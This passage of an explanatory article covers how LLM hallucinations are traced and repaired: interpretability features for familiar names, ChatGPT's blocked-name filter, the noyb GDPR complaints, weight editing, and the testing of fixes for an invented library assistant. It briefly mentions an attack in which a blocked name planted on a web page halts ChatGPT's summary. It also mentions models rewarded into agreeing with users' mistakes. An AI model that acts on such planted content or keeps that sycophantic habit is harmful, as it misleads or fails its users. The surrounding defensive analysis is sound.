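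The Karpathy hallucination occurred without any intervention. The model credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model evidently couldn't recall a paper of his. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It seems that a familiar name was enough to switch off its default of declining, whether or not it had the fact needed to answer.

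This suggests a test the library can run without access to the weights. It can ask the assistant 100 times for the birthday of Eastgate's architect, giving his name, then ask 100 more times with an invented name. If the assistant usually declines to answer for the invented name but gives dates for the real one, familiarity is a plausible but unproven cause of the error.

Some interventions didn't work as expected. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with natural activations, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

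### Familiar and unfamiliar names in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the smaller Gemma, one feature responded to known items of all four kinds, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another responded to unknown items, such as the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

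The researchers then changed the activations x at the item's name and the end of the question by adding a feature's direction d, multiplied by a strength α:

x_new = x + αd

They tried this on 100 questions about unknown items. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma decline to answer almost every time. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Ferrando and colleagues found the features with a tool trained on the pretrained Gemma, but the features also worked in the chat version, so later training apparently built on a distinction that was already there.

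They also found a possible mechanism. The "unknown" direction reduced attention to the name in the parts of later layers that normally fetch facts about it.

Both studies found that models distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names and that this affects whether they decline, but the strength of the effect differed. In the smaller Gemma, the "unknown" direction could make the model decline a question about a well-known player, which the corresponding features failed to do in Haiku. Ferrando and colleagues also made very large changes, about twice the overall size of the existing activations. Neither study measured what share of ordinary hallucinations this mechanism causes.

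A familiar name doesn't guarantee a right answer, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of error when the model did answer. In an older Gemma model, one feature predicted wrong answers before the model began to answer, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to sentences like "the cause of the fire is still under investigation."

### How much of an error a graph explains

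Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and they warn that even these cover only a small part of what the model does.

One problem is that the imitation network doesn't fully match the original. On a test set without the easiest tokens, the best version for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. For Haiku, the error in reproducing the neurons' output was 21.7%. Researchers add the missing part back so that the graph matches the model's answer, but they can't interpret that part. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated fairly well (0.72) with the effect of switching features off in the real model. However, when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both networks, the differences between the networks grew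 considerably from layer to layer.

A successful intervention, as in the Karpathy case, shows that certain features affected one answer from one model. Other features may also have contributed, since Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt. Another invented paper title may have a different cause. Tracing the error also doesn't reveal why training made a familiar name enough to suppress a refusal. Finding that out would require experiments on the training itself.

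Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Haiku because its weights are private. But according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, builds the graphs and runs interventions for models that already have a suitable imitation network.

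For a system with retrieval, the most serious gap in the graphs may be attention. They take the attention pattern as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside the right option, but didn't show how the model had picked that option. Similarly, for the library's late laptop, a graph might show that "25 cents" came from the passage about books, but not why the model used that passage instead of the one about equipment.

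## Choosing a repair and testing that it holds

A developer can often repair an error without fully knowing how the network produced it. Hase and colleagues found that knowing where a network recalls a fact hardly helps in choosing where to change it. Most repairs don't change the network at all. The choice of repair depends more on the kind of error, how soon the repair has to work, and how many other answers it might change. The options range from correcting one line of code to further training, which can alter every answer the model gives.

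### Correcting code and changing instructions

A code fault needs a correction to the code. This is the most lasting kind of repair, because the fault returns only if someone writes it again. Engineers can quickly restore an earlier version once they know which change caused the fault, though finding that out took Anthropic weeks in 2025. A correction may slow the system slightly or expose a second fault, as happened when Anthropic removed its December workaround.

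Code can also stop some learned errors from reaching users. If the library's model keeps producing "5 p.m.", a programmer can make the software read the closing time from Eastgate's page and insert it into the answer, so the network never generates the hour. This works only when the code recognises the question. It might not recognise "Can I still return a book at Eastgate at seven on Friday?", and the model would then answer as before.

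A new instruction takes effect with the next request and costs almost nothing. If the old instruction caused the error, rewriting it is the proper repair. For a learned error, a new instruction is only a stopgap, like OpenAI's instruction about goblins, and it may also change answers to unrelated questions.

### The names ChatGPT wouldn't write

An output filter can stop a false statement even if nobody knows why the model makes it. At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". 404 Media reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Willison (2024) lists these three names and three more: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

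An article reproduced in the AI Incident Database attributes the behaviour to a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user. Willison adds that software using OpenAI's models directly through the API could still get the names. The block was therefore in the ChatGPT apps and not in the weights.

At least two of the six had good reason to complain about ChatGPT. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT produced a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. He had been the whistleblower, and according to TechSpot, OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the claim. Turley wrote that ChatGPT had generated a made-up sexual harassment allegation against him, with a citation to a Washington Post article that didn't exist.

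The reasons for blocking the other names are less clear. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted by the Deccan Herald, thought legal risk might explain some of the blocks. OpenAI said only that its internal privacy tools had flagged "David Mayer", according to a report quoted by Mind Matters. OpenAI soon unblocked that name, but the other five still produced errors.

A filter like this immediately and very reliably blocks the exact words on its list, but it blocks true statements along with false ones. A student who asked about Zittrain's books got an error, and so did anyone asking about a different David Faber. The AI Incident Database's entry on the names mentions this problem for people who share them and warns of possible attacks. For example, someone might put a blocked name on a web page so that ChatGPT stops partway through summarising it. The filter can also miss the false story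 it was meant to stop if the story refers to "the mayor who reported the bribes" without giving the name.

Blocking is best kept for cases where a false answer could do serious harm and few people need the true one. It would be a poor way to fix a wrong closing time, because the library would have to stop its assistant from naming the branch.

### The noyb complaints

Whether a filter is an adequate repair is also a legal question in Europe. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and obliges companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. Article 15 lets people ask what data a company holds on them and where it came from, and Article 16 gives them a right to have false data about them corrected.

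In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority about OpenAI. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) describes a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Max Schrems, the campaigner who founded noyb, told Fortune (2024) that he was that person. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it could block output for prompts with his name only by blocking all information about him.

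That reply is unflattering but technically plausible. If the model never learned the birthday, the weights may hold no wrong date to correct, and blocking one date could lead the model to give another. noyb objects that ChatGPT gave a date instead of telling users it lacked the information, so by noyb's account, declining to answer would have been better.

noyb (2025) filed the second complaint with the Norwegian authority in March 2025 on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the right number and gender of his children.

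By then ChatGPT had stopped telling the story. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) explains that OpenAI had updated the system to search the web when someone asks who a person is. This repair adds a source, which suits a model whose knowledge is missing or out of date. It works as soon as the right page appears in the search results, and the page's owner can keep it current without changing the model. It requires running a search and processing a longer input. It fails if the system doesn't run the search, the search returns nothing, or the model doesn't use the results.

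noyb isn't satisfied with this because the false data may still be inside the model. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output, to fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results, and to pay a fine. The first request may be hard to apply to the weights. Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argue that hallucinations are new information and not copies of false training data. If they are right about this case, no false record of a murder exists to delete. The model may still tend to continue an ordinary name with a crime story, and only training or abstention would address that.

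OpenAI told reporters in 2025 that it was still reviewing Holmen's case and researching ways to reduce hallucinations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, warns users not to rely on the accuracy of its models' output. People can ask for a correction or removal, and OpenAI will consider the request based on the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". noyb argues that a disclaimer can't cancel a legal duty.

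Neither case has produced a decision. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the first complaint, records that the Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May 2024 and concluded in September that it wasn't solely responsible for the case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, shows the complaint still pending after two years and five months. The Irish commission had also taken the lead on Holmen's complaint by June 2025, and noyb's log lists that one as pending after one year and eight months.

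We may first have to decide whether a hallucinated statement counts as personal data at all. Jansen and Meyerdierks think this depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen seems likely to count as appearing factual because it includes his real home town and family details.

### Changing one fact in the weights

Weight editing, also called model editing, is meant to correct a single fact without retraining the model. It suits a false claim that the model makes consistently. It requires access to the weights, so a library that rents its model can't use it.

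ROME, the method Meng and colleagues used to test their causal tracing, treats one table of weights, W, as a store of facts. When the model reads a name, earlier parts of the network produce a list of numbers k, the key. Multiplying W by k gives another list, the value, which passes information about that name to later layers. Suppose the model gives the wrong husband for the photographer Grete Stern. The developer first searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Horacio Coppola", then changes W so that her key produces v. The simplest change that does this is

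W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. But a different name, with a key m, is affected too. Its value changes by

(v − Wk) × (k·m)/(k·k)

If the two keys have nothing in common, k·m is zero and the second name is unaffected. If the fraction is 0.1, the second name receives a tenth of the change meant for Grete Stern. One such disturbance rarely matters, but after 1,000 edits of similar size in random directions, the disturbances would add up to about √1,000 × 0.1, or 3.2 times the size of a full edit. ROME's actual formula includes a correction that protects keys common in ordinary text, which reduces these disturbances but doesn't eliminate them.

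Some other methods train a second network to calculate the change in the weights. Others use ordinary training but update only some of the weights. Still others leave the original weights unchanged and store new facts in added components.

### How edits perform under realistic tests

Researchers have reported success rates around 96% for weight editing. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) retested six methods on 19,249 questions drawn from three well-known question sets. They edited a small model, Llama 2 7B, one question at a time, using only questions it had got wrong, and graded its answers as they would those of any question-answering system. The average success rate was 38.5%. Rates ranged from 61.1% for FT-M, a restricted form of fine-tuning, and 58.5% for ROME to 1.2% for GRACE, which stores facts in an added component.

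Most of the difference came from how earlier studies tested the edits, since success on older question sets also fell sharply under realistic conditions. One problem was teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the right answer along with the question. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the model then predicts all the answer's tokens in a single pass, so no prediction depends on the model's own earlier output. It can get credit for "Coppola" after "Horacio" even if it would have begun with another name when generating the answer itself.

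Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each condition on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B. Here are the results for ROME and for WISE, another method that uses added memory. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Condition of the test | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies' method | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| The question comes with ordinary task instructions | 93.0% | 83.8% |
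| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the answer, instead of a count of matching tokens | 78.3% | 48.2% |
| The answer runs until the model stops by itself | 55.6% | 10.8% |

The last step had the largest effect. Earlier tests cut the model's answer to the length of the correct one, which hid anything the model generated after that point. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, then repeated his name over and over. Repeating the right name is a less serious error than naming the wrong physicist, so 38.5% may understate how often the edit added the new fact to the model. A user would still see a broken answer, and the code can't trim it without knowing where the correct part ends.

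A single edit did little damage to unrelated answers. But real systems need many corrections, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row and then tested them all. ROME's success fell to 0.1% on all three models. FT-M did best, with an average of 40.5%. The paper gives 9.3% as the average for the other methods, but its table shows that this figure includes FT-M. Without FT-M, the average is about 3%.

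The edits also destroyed much of what the models already knew. On a test of whether unrelated answers stayed the same, where 100% means no damage, FT-M scored between 0.4% and 20.4%. GRACE scored 100%, but at most 2.2% of its edits worked. In a smaller test with 100 edits in five groups, later groups disrupted earlier ones, and each new group was harder to insert than the last. Making all the edits at once helped one method, MEMIT, but no combination of method and group size reached 30% success for 1,000 edits on Llama 3 8B.

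These figures don't include failures to answer questions that follow from an edited fact. If the model now answers that Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola, it should also be able to answer "Who was Horacio Coppola's wife?" and "In which country was Grete Stern's husband born?" Researchers call this portability, and Yang and colleagues left it out because they were studying factual recall, not reasoning. Edited models are likely to fail some of these questions, because models trained on a fact in one direction often fail to recall it in the other, and models trained on two invented facts struggled to combine them. Editing the value stored for Grete Stern also doesn't directly change what the network recalls about Coppola.

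All three models were small and are now old, and newer methods may do better. But editing seems usable for at most a few important facts in a model whose weights the developer controls. For the library, adding a page to the collection is easier, and someone can correct the page again later.

### Further training and abstention

Further training suits errors that affect many answers, such as agreeing with users' mistakes or ignoring the supplied documents. It can take days or weeks and has to include a new round of tests. It can produce large gains when the data match the fault, as when extra training raised Olmo 3's spelling score by 16 points.

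Further training is a poor way to correct a single closing time. The model may learn the fact in one wording but fail to use it in another, and the fact will be out of date when the hours change. Training on new material can also erase old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Applying FT-M, a restricted form of training, a thousand times in a row can cause severe forgetting.

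Some questions have no right answer to teach, either because no source contains it or because the model can't reliably remember it. The repair is then to make the model abstain, by using rewards that don't favour guessing or, if the model responds to it, by stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. The model will also withhold some right answers. With Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, GPT-5 lost about one right answer for every four wrong ones it avoided. That loss would be well worth accepting for Schrems's birthday, but less so for the library if the lost answers included opening hours printed on its own pages.

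A model that can abstain may decline to answer questions it could have got right, and may still guess when a name looks familiar.

### Testing the repair

Suppose the right page reaches the model, but the assistant still gives 5 p.m. as Eastgate's Friday closing time in 11% of its answers. A librarian adds a line to the system prompt: "Eastgate closes at 8 p.m. on Fridays." Before trusting this repair, she tests it on four sets of questions, with these invented results:

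| Questions | Answers tested | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original question, repeated | 300 | 33 | 0 |
| 30 rewordings, 10 times each | 300 | 36 | 10 |
| 20 consequences, 10 times each | 200 | 44 | 25 |
| 1,000 unrelated questions, once each | 1,000 | 88 | 95 |

Zero errors in 300 answers doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

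(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 300 answers, the limit is about 1%. If 2,000 readers a month ask this question, as many as 20 of them could still get the wrong time. A limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean answers. Thirty clean answers in a row are enough to show that the repair had some effect, since that would happen only about 3% of the time at the old error rate of 11%. But the new rate could still be nearly 10%.

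The calculation assumes that the answers vary independently. At temperature 0, the 300 answers would be nearly identical, so they would provide little more evidence than one answer. They also cover only one of the many ways readers word the question.

In this example, the wording "Eastgate Fri late opening??" produced all ten errors among the rewordings. The overall error rate of 3.3% is misleading, because most readers would get the right time but anyone who used that wording would always get the wrong one. Even if the 30 wordings tested are a fair sample of what readers type, one failure among them means that up to about 15% of all wordings could fail. The librarian would learn more from testing new wordings than from repeating the old ones.

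Some questions depend on the closing time without asking for it, such as "Which branches are open after six on Friday?" and "Can I collect a reservation at Eastgate at seven on Friday?" The repair removed fewer than half of the errors on these questions. The model has the new sentence in its input but doesn't always apply it to them.

On the unrelated questions, the new line corrected 12 wrong answers and made 19 right ones wrong. McNemar's test gives (12 − 19)² / 31 = 1.6, below the threshold of 3.84, so the total is no evidence of harm. The 19 new errors are still worth reading. If eight of them give 8 p.m. as Eastgate's Saturday closing time, the librarian has found a side effect that the total doesn't show. Questions similar to the repaired one are the most likely to be affected, so a test set should include plenty of them.

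Later versions need the same tests. When Eastgate changes its hours in January, the new line will itself become a design error. If the developer replaces the model, the old failure may return, or the line may no longer be necessary. The librarian can keep all four sets and run them with and without the repair after every change to the model, the prompt or the search. If the errors don't return without the line, she can delete it. In this case, she should probably delete the line anyway, have code copy the hours from the page, and repeat the tests.

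### Matching causes to repairs

| Cause | Test that reveals it | Repair | How lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code or a faulty chip | The error rate drops on a reference version or another machine | Correct the code or replace the chip | Lasting, unless a later change brings the fault back |
| A bad setting or instruction | The error rate drops in replays without it | Restore or rewrite it | Until someone edits the prompt or replaces the model |
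| A missing or outdated document | The stored copies don't contain the right answer | Add or refresh the page | Until the page goes out of date |
| The right passage doesn't reach the model | The passage ranks too low or is absent from the saved input | Change the search, the reranker or the length limit | Until the collection changes a great deal |
| The model misreads a passage | The answer is wrong with all the passages and right with one | Send fewer passages, or copy the value with code | Copying works while the page keeps its layout |
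| A fact the model never learned | No source has it, and the answer tends to vary between runs | Add a source, or make the model abstain | Needs a new test with each model |
| A false fact the model learned | The same false answer appears without any documents | Add a source, or edit the weights for a few facts | Edits can fade after further edits and don't carry over to a new model |
| A habit that a reward encouraged | The reward scores such answers higher, and the habit grows in training | Correct the reward and retrain, with an instruction in the meantime | Lasting if later training data don't contain the habit |
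| Tokens, or too many steps in one pass | The answer is right when the model spells the word or writes out the steps | Written reasoning or a tool | As long as the model uses them |
| Harmful false claims with no better repair yet | They persist after the other repairs | Block the output | As long as the wording matches the filter, with true answers lost too |
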